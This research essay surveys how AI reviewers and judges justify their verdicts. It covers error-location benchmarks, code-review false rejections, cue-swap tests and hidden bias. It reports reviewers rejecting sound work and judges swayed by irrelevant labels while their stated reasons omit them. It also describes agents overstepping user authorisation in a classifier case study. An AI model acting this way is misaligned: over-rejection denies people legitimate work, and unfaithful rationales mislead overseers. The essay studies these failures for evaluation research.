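A critic can pick the right step and still give an unsound reason, as the paper's opening example shows. The problem is to find four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. If the smallest is x and the sum is y², then 4x + 12 = y². The solution concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic rejects this step as too strong, arguing that y only has to be even, and Yang and colleagues present the rejection as a success.

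The solution's claim is true. If y were 4, then x would be 1, which isn't even. For x to be even, y has to be two more than a multiple of 4. The smallest possibility is y = 6, which gives 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, and both 4 and 8 are divisible by 4. A critic could fairly object that the solution doesn't justify its claim properly, but the reason this critic gave is false. A score based on step numbers would still give the critic full marks.

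Some benchmarks from late 2026 measure detecting an error separately from locating it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) gives separate scores for detecting an implanted error, locating the first wrong step, and raising a false alarm on the clean solution. *DATUM* (2026), a system for checking spatial reasoning, includes a test that plants an error in each of 283 correct arguments and compares the statement a verifier identifies as wrong with the one that was altered.

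### What experts' annotations make testable

To tell whether a reviewer rejected work for the right reason, researchers need to know what was wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) contains sound and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Experts marked or described the errors. For the science questions, 20 specialists, most with doctorates, reviewed and often rewrote the flawed solutions. They tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, while leaving one clear first mistake.

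Each reviewer model then had to say whether a solution was flawed and identify the error. A separate model compared the reviewer's description of the error with the expert's. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini show how much these two abilities can differ. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that o3-mini never named the expert's error in work it accepted.

| Kind of work | Flawed items rejected | Expert's error named | Correct rejections without the expert's error |
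|---|---|---|---|
| Science solutions | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35% |
| Mathematics and other technical solutions | 98.9% | 74.7% | 24% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 90.3% | 71.5% | 21% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 78.1% | 66.2% | 15% |
| Sentences about law | 48.5% | 45.9% | 5% |
| Sentences about surgery | 84.7% | 81.9% | 3% |

The gaps for law and surgery are small partly because the reviewer judged one sentence at a time and did not have to search a long argument for the mistake. Lojban is an exception. A model may detect that a Lojban sentence is wrong without being able to identify which rule it breaks, much as native speakers do with their own language.

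The percentages in the last column are probably too high as estimates of what reviewers detect but can't state, partly because experts and reviewers can reasonably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Even when Recchia and colleagues gave a Claude model both the correct and the flawed science solutions, the first error it identified matched the experts' answer only 73.8% of the time. If that is about as much agreement as one can expect, a reviewer that explained all of o3-mini's correct rejections would have scored about 71% (0.958 × 0.738). o3-mini's 61.8% is 9 points below that, whereas the raw gap is 34 points. For technical solutions, where the Claude model matched the experts 92.6% of the time, the same calculation leaves a shortfall of 17 points.

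Some of the correct rejections may also have been lucky. o3-mini rejected 44.5% of the *sound* science solutions, so it may have rejected some flawed solutions over something harmless and missed the real error. In the debate experiments described earlier, people who reviewed a weak judge's correct rejections attributed many of them to luck.

A third explanation is that the reviewer solved the problem itself. Nearly all of the flawed science and technical solutions end in a wrong answer, and a model that gets a different answer has good reason to reject them without finding the faulty step. It would fail the error-naming task, but it could give its own derivation for someone to check. Whether a rule requiring reasons would discard this rejection depends on what the rule counts as a reason. A sensible rule would accept a demonstration that the final answer is wrong, just as it would accept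 an input that makes a program fail.

Stronger models have closed some of the gap. The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* adds o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. The best model named the error an expert had identified in 87.4% of flawed technical solutions, close to o3's 90.5% when it could also see the correct solution. For science, the figures were 69.1% and 78.5%. In Lojban, the best model named 86.6% of the errors, about the same share as a human expert.

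The hardest test involved arguments about whether a program works. When an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, the best model named the same flaw as an expert in 40.1% of cases, while a second human expert did so in only 26.4%. These figures rose to 76.8% and 59.6% when the conclusion was wrong. Reviewers seem to realize there is a flaw to look for when the conclusion is wrong.

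### Finding the right place and still getting the verdict wrong

A reviewer can also point to the right passage without being able to tell whether it contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. The most common failure for most models was to say that both notes contained an error. In these cases, the models cited the sentence with the real error 69% of the time on one English dataset, compared with 12.6% for random choice. The average ranged from 42% to 87% across four datasets.

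The models often cited the same sentence after someone had corrected it. On the English dataset, this happened in 38% of the pairs they wrongly rejected twice. Perhaps they had learned which kind of sentence tends to contain an error, such as the one giving the diagnosis, without being able to tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one. A rule that only required reviewers to cite a passage would let these false rejections through. Catching them would require reviewers to explain what is wrong with the sentence and how to correct it.

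### How much goes unstated

On the available evidence, AI reviewers fail to state only a small share of the flaws they detect in short pieces of work, such as single sentences about surgery or law. The share is largest for long scientific and technical arguments. In up to a third of its correct rejections of such work, o3-mini did not name the error the expert had identified, though the share in which it detected a flaw but could not state it was probably nearer a tenth to a fifth. The best 2025 models did better, and there is little reason to think their successors are worse, but there are no comparable figures for the newest models.

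A reviewer can often show that a short program is wrong by finding an input on which it fails, without explaining the bug. This is harder for large software projects, where a defect may lie in the interaction of many parts. The evidence is weakest for essays, summaries and other work without a definite right answer. The 2022 experiments found a lasting gap on summaries, and nobody seems to have repeated them with current models. A rule requiring reasons would be riskiest for this kind of work, because correct rejections may be hard to justify and false reasons hard to refute.

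## Whether asking for reasons changes what is rejected

Asking a reviewer for reasons may change its verdict, even when it can name a flaw. The request might make it read the work more closely, or make it look for something to object to. In either case, a developer who adds the request also changes the reviewer's error rates.

### Three prompts for the same programs

Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether asking for reasons changes what is rejected in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

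Farrag's averages of the results show that reviewers wrongly rejected 41.9% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, about 51% when they added an explanation, and 60.7% when they added an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs they wrongly accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The reviewers became stricter, and they made more mistakes overall on an equal mix of correct and buggy programs.

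The effect varied a great deal between models. GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on one benchmark rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. A small Mistral model rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its decisions, but more when it also had to write a fix.

The request for an explanation could affect the verdict even though the prompts put the verdict first, because the model had read the instruction to explain and repair before it wrote "yes" or "no". Jin and Chen suggest that such instructions may signal a stricter standard, under which slow or inelegant code also fails. Models also tend to go along with the premise of a request, and a request for a fix suggests that something is broken.

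Many of the reasons were poor. Of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48.2% claimed a logic error, often without a testable counterexample. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. The longest prompt had told reviewers to refer to specific lines, conditions or behaviours, so asking for a specific reason is not enough to get one. A rule that threw out untestable reasons would have prevented some of these false rejections, though it is unclear how many.

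### Errors in the answer key

A false-rejection rate is only as accurate as the labels marking which programs are correct. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026, using the same programs and prompts with six current models, and found serious faults in the benchmarks.

The worst were in Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which supplied 533 of the pairs. Each of its released tests defines a function containing three checks but never calls it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag added the missing call, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs.

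The 533 pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so the same "correct" program appeared about six times on average. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests, and they appeared 46 times in total. A reviewer that rightly rejected them every time would have been scored as making 46 false rejections. Among the buggy programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to a program that passed its tests.

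Farrag removed programs whose labels were contradicted, or could not be confirmed, by stronger tests, and added Java translations of some tasks. The resulting set had 1,036 programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. On these audited labels, the false rejection rate was 10.6% with a verdict alone, 14.0% with an explanation and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix.

Each reviewer saw each program under every prompt, so Farrag could compare verdicts pair by pair. Between the shortest and longest prompts, 158 verdicts on correct programs switched from accept to reject and 22 switched the other way. The false rejection rate rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Farrag had decided beforehand that a rise of five points would justify changing prompts. Because the interval includes smaller rises, the result is inconclusive on whether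 to change them. False acceptance changed little, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

Some of the remaining "correct" programs were wrong too. One task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the program returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Farrag examined all 135 programs that at least one reviewer had rejected under the longest prompt and found 39 defective ones that earlier checks had missed. In 29 of the 39 cases, a rejecting reviewer had already identified the fault. Rejections without reasons would have flagged the same programs, but someone would have had to find each fault from scratch.

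Of the 424 programs labelled correct, 79 failed on valid inputs. After Farrag settled the disputed labels using the written requirements, reviewers had wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix, a rise of 2.2 points. The rise is 3.7 points if programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer Java can store, still count as correct. These rates may be slightly too low because Farrag looked hardest at rejected programs, so a defect that every reviewer missed probably remains in the data as a correct acceptance.

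| False rejection | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | not calculated | 20.3% |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | not calculated | 5.9% |

In every row, asking for an explanation and a fix multiplies the false rejection rate by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The number of extra false rejections has shrunk mainly because the starting rate has fallen. Larger models also seem less affected. On the audited labels, the rate rose 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Haiku, and the difference between a larger and a smaller Qwen model was similar.

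### What the extra rejections buy

The six reviewers correctly rejected buggy programs 3,643 times under the longest prompt, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the task's tests. On the two most demanding sets of tests, the figure was 85.1%, which is probably closer to the share of fixes that really work.

Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. This is far higher than the rates for long scientific solutions in the previous section, presumably because these programs are short and most contain one small change. Jin and Chen reported much lower rates, between 38% and 75%, but they checked whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category of bug. Under that check, a reviewer could point to the faulty line and still be marked wrong for describing the mistake as "missing logic" when the benchmark's category is "value misuse".

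Suppose a team submits 100 programs, of which 10 are buggy. The adjudicated rates give:

| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs rejected | 90 × 3.7% = 3.3 | 90 × 5.9% = 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 10 × 99.0% = 9.9 | 10 × 99.2% = 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.9 × 93.1% = 9.2 |

The team gets about nine working repairs for two extra false rejections, which seems worthwhile if the author model would otherwise have to find each bug itself. On the audited labels, the number of extra false rejections rises to 4.9, which is less attractive but may still be worthwhile.

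The longer prompt is a bad choice for a pipeline that uses only the verdict, such as a training pipeline that turns every rejection into a score of zero and discards the text. It catches only about 0.02 more buggy programs per hundred submissions, which is too little benefit to justify the two extra false rejections.

Applying the fixes automatically would also be risky. Reviewers proposed 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, and 35 of these fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run. At that rate, applying fixes for the 5.3 false rejections in the example would break about 1.5 working programs.

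One way to avoid the problem is to ask for only a verdict first, then request an explanation in a separate call if the verdict is a rejection, so that the request can't influence the verdict. Farrag notes that this arrangement is untested. It would also produce some awkward cases, because reviewers sometimes change their verdict when asked again. Where Farrag had two answers to the same request, 28 of 167 initial false rejections became acceptances the second time.

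### Running the fix to check the rejection

A proposed fix is useful even to someone who has no intention of adopting it. If the reviewer is right, the fixed program should behave differently from the original on some input, and better. Jin and Chen built a *fix-guided filter* on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix.
2. Another model reads the requirement and generates additional test inputs.
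3. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on the new inputs.
4. If both pass the tests and give the same outputs on the new inputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter overturns the rejection.
5. If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
6. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
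7. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

For example, a reviewer might reject a sorting program because it "does not handle empty lists" and add a line that returns an empty list in that case. If the original already returned an empty list, the two programs behave identically, and the filter discards the objection without anyone having to read it.

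In the original study, the filter cut false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another, though the second benchmark's tests never ran. Farrag found a smaller effect with working tests and current models. The filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, 39 because the original program and the fix behaved identically and 23 because the fix failed where the original did not. Overall, the filter lowered false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%.

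Those numbers understate the filter's performance. In 82 of the cases where it let a rejection stand, the fix and the original program, which was labeled correct, gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag replayed all 82 and found that the requirement supported the fix in 57 and the original in only two, so most of these rejections were right and the label was wrong. Among programs without known defects, the filter overturned 30 of 58 false rejections.

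Step 5 is the weakest part of the procedure. A bad fix doesn't prove that the original program is sound, since a reviewer can find a real bug and still fix it badly. Without step 5, false rejection would have been 10.0%, so most of the benefit on the audited programs came from step 4.

The filter does not seem to need hidden tests, since it worked about equally well when Farrag gave it only the examples in the requirement. But it works only on output that a computer can run, so it doesn't help with an essay or a proof in ordinary prose.

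Letting a reviewer run code is not a substitute. Farrag also tested OpenAI's coding agent on 300 programs, which it was allowed to run. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs showed whether the fix worked, but not whether the original program was broken. The agent accepted no buggy programs and rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

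### Reasons before or after the verdict

Asking for a reason may have a different effect if the reviewer has to write it before giving a verdict. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. As in the Python studies, the reviewers mostly erred by rejecting correct designs. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false-rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

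Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict and then a short reason. A second version reversed the order and told the reviewer to trace the design step by step before deciding. This raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for three models that normally give short answers, mostly by reducing false rejections. It had little effect on models that already reasoned at length.

The second version made two changes at once, so Mahmud tested them separately on the three models:

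| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict first** | baseline | about 1 point worse |
| **Reason first** | about 8 points better | about 14 points better |

When the verdict came first, telling the model to trace the design tripled the length of the answers but did not improve accuracy, because the model had already committed to a verdict before it began tracing. In 15 answers in the standard format, a model gave a verdict, worked through the design, and reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. In one, the model approved a circuit and then wrote that it computed XOR when the specification called for XNOR. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first.

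Jin and Chen found 61 similar cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Part of the harm in their experiment may therefore come from asking for a reason too late for it to change the verdict.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), the shorter paper that preceded their study, gives some support for this. It tested a prompt that had the reviewer summarise what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two. The prompt didn't ask for a fix. GPT-4o's false rejections fell from 47.6% to 14.6% on one benchmark, with smaller gains on the other two. But the paper measured only how often reviewers accepted correct code, so the reviewers may simply have become more lenient.

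Writing the reason first can make a reviewer stricter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The models accepted more answers when they gave the verdict before the critique, and verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. One possible explanation is that a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique, which then influences its verdict. Reasoning first probably helps when the reasoning is good, and circuit designs give a model something definite to trace.

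### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The two-stage permission classifier in Claude Code, described earlier, appears to show a much larger benefit from adding written reasoning to a one-word verdict. Alongside the error rates already given, Anthropic reports one for data leaks:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
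| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of asking for reasons, because the two stages also differ in other ways. As noted earlier, only the first is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second also sees only actions that the first wanted to block, so it can overturn a block but never add one. False rejection could therefore only fall and false acceptance could only rise, however good or bad the reasoning was.

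The second stage overturned about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but only 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks, so it was clearly telling good actions from bad ones. Perhaps a second one-word answer, without the instruction to err towards blocking, would have done much the same, since the one-word format may not itself reduce accuracy much. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared judges' first words with their full answers when the judges chose between two responses. Accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

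A clean test would run four versions of the classifier on every action, with and without the cautious instruction and with and without reasoning, much as Mahmud did. It would also need more than 52 dangerous actions, because a 17% miss rate in a sample that small is only about nine misses and is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's account of the misses suggests how reasoning can go wrong. In most of those it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, for permission to overwrite the project's shared history. When asked to reconsider a rejection, the classifier sometimes found permission that the user had not given, whereas the code reviewers found nonexistent faults when asked to justify one.

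## Whether stated reasons reveal the cause of a rejection

Running a program on a failing input can prove that it has a bug, but not that the reviewer rejected it because of the bug. Researchers test what influenced a verdict by changing one thing about the submission and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The cue-swap test

The made-up dates that Marioriyad and colleagues attached to pairs of answers are an example of a *cue-swap test*. An AI judge reads a question and two answers, each followed by a label that should not matter, then picks the better answer and gives a short reason. It later gets the same pair with the labels exchanged. The researchers calculate two rates:

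- The *verdict shift rate* measures how far the judge's choices move when the labels swap.
- The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that mention the label.

If the first rate is high and the second is near zero, the label is influencing verdicts and the rationales don't show it.

The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates. GPT-4o's selection rates of 72% and 42%, mentioned earlier, give a shift of 30 points. Across its 100 pairs, 36 verdicts could have moved towards the newer date and 6 away from it, which would give the same shift with 42 flips. The reported figure therefore measures the label's net effect, and the true number of flips is at least as high. This calculation has the advantage that random flips tend to cancel out.

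Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. These are the results for five of the judges when the labels were dates:

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift, stories | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
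| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates.

Qwen's results show that a judge can mention a label often and still follow it. A judge can also mention a label often when it has little or no effect on the verdicts. On factual answers, Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that judges sometimes mentioned citations even when they declared a tie. Counting mentions is therefore a poor way for an auditor to tell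 whether a label affected the verdicts.

A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and a judge that can't check every claim might reasonably allow for that. This defence is weaker for short stories, and it doesn't excuse a rationale that credits the winning answer's clarity without mentioning the date.

### Newer judges

All of these judges are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five recent ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a wider range of cues. They also sent each original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their minds for no reason. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that rerunning identical comparisons at the most predictable setting changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Lukassen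 and colleagues subtract this noise:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition.

The researchers call a judge biased only if the excess is clearly above 5 points. By that standard, none of the five recent judges favoured an answer because of its position, a claim that most people preferred it, or a famous model's name. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of at most 6 points for the recent judges, compared with 21 and 37 for two older ones.

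The recent judges still responded to other cues, marking down good answers with added padding, an emotional tone or a citation. Some of this may be sound judgement, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear. The study measured changes in verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judges' explanations mentioned the cues.

Authority also seems to influence recent models less. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models a two-sentence argument against their earlier answer and attributed it either to an anonymous assistant or to a specialist. The specialist label raised the share of changed answers by an average of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3) in four models from 2026, and by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three older models.

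A more forceful cue had a much larger effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the type of task.

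Some of the judges' explanations were candid. One judge confirmed that all 200 records in a database transfer had arrived correctly, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work. Another agreed that a script met every stated requirement but marked it down because two of its commands weren't "meaningful". The task had not asked for that, so anyone who read it could refute the objection.

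A third judge is harder to catch because its stated reason may well be true. It confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files into new folders, but failed the work, saying that some of the placements were "debatable". Only a comparison of the two runs reveals that the same judge had passed the same placements when it had no note.

When Brown and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cite a specific observation for every requirement, the share of its correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced that share to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. A judge isn't wrong in principle to give an expert's opinion some weight, since such opinions normally have some value.

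### A causal account of rationalization

*Faithful or Fabricated?* sets out more precisely what it means for a label to affect a reason. Let X be the texts under review, C the labels, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. A judge is *cue-invariant* if changing the labels while keeping the texts fixed changes neither the ranking nor the explanation:

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

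where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises a summary's fluency. When the first equation fails, the label has moved the verdict, which the paper calls *outcome anchoring*. When the second fails, the label has moved the explanation, or *rationale anchoring*. A judge can reach the same verdict under both sets of labels and still adjust its reasons to suit them, so a test that only counts changed verdicts would miss this.

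Satisfying both equations doesn't prove that explanations are faithful. A judge that always chose the first summary and praised its clarity would ignore the labels, but its explanations would be false.

The experiments used five small open models as judges and a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so there was little real difference to judge. The judges worked under five conditions:

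1. *Blind*: no labels.
2. *Truth*: labels stating whether a language model or an older summarising program wrote each summary.
3. *Flip*: the same labels, reversed.
4. *Placebo*: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
5. *Reveal-after*: reversed labels, followed by the true ones and a chance to revise the verdict.

In the last condition, judges that gave a verdict and a brief explanation changed 76–85% of their verdicts when the true labels appeared. Telling judges to first assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference. The rate fell to 5–22% under a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge writes notes with supporting quotations, can't edit them afterwards, and must base its scores and verdict on them.

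Locking the notes probably contributed to this improvement, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. Part of the improvement could come from ties, because judges using locked notes declared a tie on 82–94% of unlabelled pairs that were equivalent, while ordinary judges almost never did. But judges that followed the criteria without locking their notes also declared ties on 71–84% of those pairs, and they still changed about 80% of their verdicts after the reveal.

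The evidence on rewritten explanations is less convincing. When the verdict stayed the same, the paper reports that explanations changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so a higher score is hard to believe for two comments on the same pair of summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. In another test, where one summary had extra padding, the ordinary judges' explanations changed by a more plausible 0.14–0.18.

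Even with locked notes, a label could influence which faults the judges looked for, because the judges could see the labels while writing their notes.

### How true grounds can add up to an unfair pattern

A reviewer can be biased without inventing defects. It may look harder for faults in some authors' work, or it may notice the same fault in two submissions and excuse it in only one, which is called *selective enforcement*.

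Suppose models A and B each submit 100 programs, and 40 of each model's programs have one serious defect. The reviewer never rejects a sound program. It finds 90% of A's defects and rejects every program in which it finds one. It finds 60% of B's defects and dismisses a quarter of the ones it finds as minor.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective programs | 40 | 40 |
| Defects the reviewer finds | 36 | 24 |
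| Defects it finds but excuses | 0 | 6 |
| Programs it rejects | 36 | 18 |
| Defective programs it accepts | 4 | 22 |

An auditor who checks all 54 rejections will confirm every one. Yet the reviewer rejects A's work twice as often as B's, although the two are equally good. Anyone who uses the rejections to choose between the models will pick B, and 22 of B's defective programs will go into use.

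In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a real case of selective enforcement. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a factor only 12.4% of the time.

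AI code reviewers can also notice a defect and still approve the work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined AI reviews of code changes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the reviewer named a specific problem with how the code worked and approved it anyway. In 106 other mistaken approvals, the reviewer raised no concern. Those who named a problem may have thought that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. Nothing suggests that the reviewers were more lenient with some authors than with others.

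There is less evidence that reviewers look harder at some authors' work. Alharbi (2026) tested this directly in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* by planting 145 errors in 55 research papers and giving the papers prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none. Two older open models found about as many errors in each case, and their scores barely changed. But they found only 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions, so the result may not apply to reviewers that search more thoroughly. By contrast, *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that scores rose by an average of 0.25 points when a sentence attributed the paper to a "world-leading lab". A reviewer could score famous authors more generously while searching everyone's work equally hard.

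A reviewer may treat authors differently even without labels identifying them. For example, it might recognise the style of a model from its own family and favour that model's work, as discussed later.

### Comparing like cases

Supporters of the grounds view can reply that reasons make unfairness easier to find, even if they don't reveal its cause. Unlike a bare rejection, a reason implies a standard that a developer can check against the reviewer's other decisions. If a reviewer says it rejected a program for crashing on an empty list, the developer can look for accepted programs that crash the same way.

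In the example above, the reviewer found six defects in B's programs and excused them. Its reasons could reveal this, but only if it recorded them when it accepted the work. A rule that requires reasons only for rejections would leave no record of those defects.

Counterexamples could help find the 16 defects that the reviewer missed in B's work. If both models attempted the same tasks, a developer could take every input that broke one of A's programs and run it on B's program for the same task. This would miss defects that only B's programs have, and finding those would require re-reviewing a sample of accepted work.

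In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, when reviewers wrongly rejected a code change, they mostly objected to behaviour that the official solution shared. Anyone with the stated objection could apply it to the official solution and see that it would rule out that solution too.

The comparison is harder when a standard is vague. "Too much debt" can be grounds for rejecting one applicant but not another with a better credit history, and two real applicants always differ in some way that could justify different treatment. The inconsistency in the loan case is obvious only because everything except religion was identical. A standard such as "debt payments above 40% of income" gives a reviewer less discretion, but it also leads to the rejection of some applicants who deserve an exception.

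### What a swap test can and cannot show

A swap test changes the label but keeps the work the same, which shows whether the label changes verdicts on average. It works even if no rationale mentions the label and every stated defect is real. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard statistical method that counts only the pairs where the decision changed. If the label had no effect, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other. A split of 21 to 19 would be unremarkable, while 30 to 10 would be strong evidence of an effect.

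The test usually can't identify which rejections the label caused. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts when the labels are swapped and 5% when it is rerun with nothing changed, any particular flip could be noise. Running each version several times would help, but it would take several times as much compute.

A shift in verdicts also doesn't show that the verdicts got worse. In Tang and Lin's main experiment, where the other source gave only an opposite answer, the specialist label made Gemini 2.0 Flash change its answer less often and raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure the harm.

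Even if a test finds no bias, the reviewer may have one that nobody tested for. Arcuschin and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model read a sample of cases and propose attributes that might matter. Their system rediscovered known biases involving race and gender, and found new ones, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. In hiring decisions, that preference counted as hidden in only one of the seven models. The other six cited the applicant's Spanish too often for it to count, so stated reasons do sometimes reveal what influenced a decision.

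Some cues cannot be swapped without changing the work itself. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers in different styles while keeping the content the same. AI reviewers criticised the presentation slightly less often when the English read like a native speaker's. The difference could reflect bias against non-native writers or a fair response to clearer prose.

In most of these experiments, the judge also chooses between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting one. Labels probably matter most when the decision is close. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. A label is therefore unlikely to get an obviously broken program accepted, but it could change the verdict on a borderline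 one.

Researchers can test a stated reason the same way. They repair the defect that the reviewer named, change nothing else, and submit the work again. If the reviewer still rejects it, the defect was not needed for the verdict. The reviewers in Farrag's study rejected nearly all buggy programs and few of the sound ones, so the bugs must have caused most of those rejections. The models that reviewed clinical notes did worse on this test, since they often rejected the corrected note too and cited the same sentence.

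Each submission has four versions, with the defect left in or repaired and the label kept or swapped. In the earlier example of the contractor's function, the reviewer would reject only the version with both the bug and the contractor's name. The rejection depends on both, so a rationale that names only the bug is true but gives just part of the cause.

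## Checking a reviewer's reasons and rewarding sound ones

A reason that only partly explains why the reviewer rejected the work is still useful if the defect it describes is real. Ordinary training rewards the verdict and ignores the reasons, so it does little to teach reviewers to report only real defects.

### Full marks for an invented defect

*DeepSeekMath-V2* ran into this problem when training a model to grade proofs. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had another model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error scores 0.

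The verifier reads a proof, lists any issues, and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

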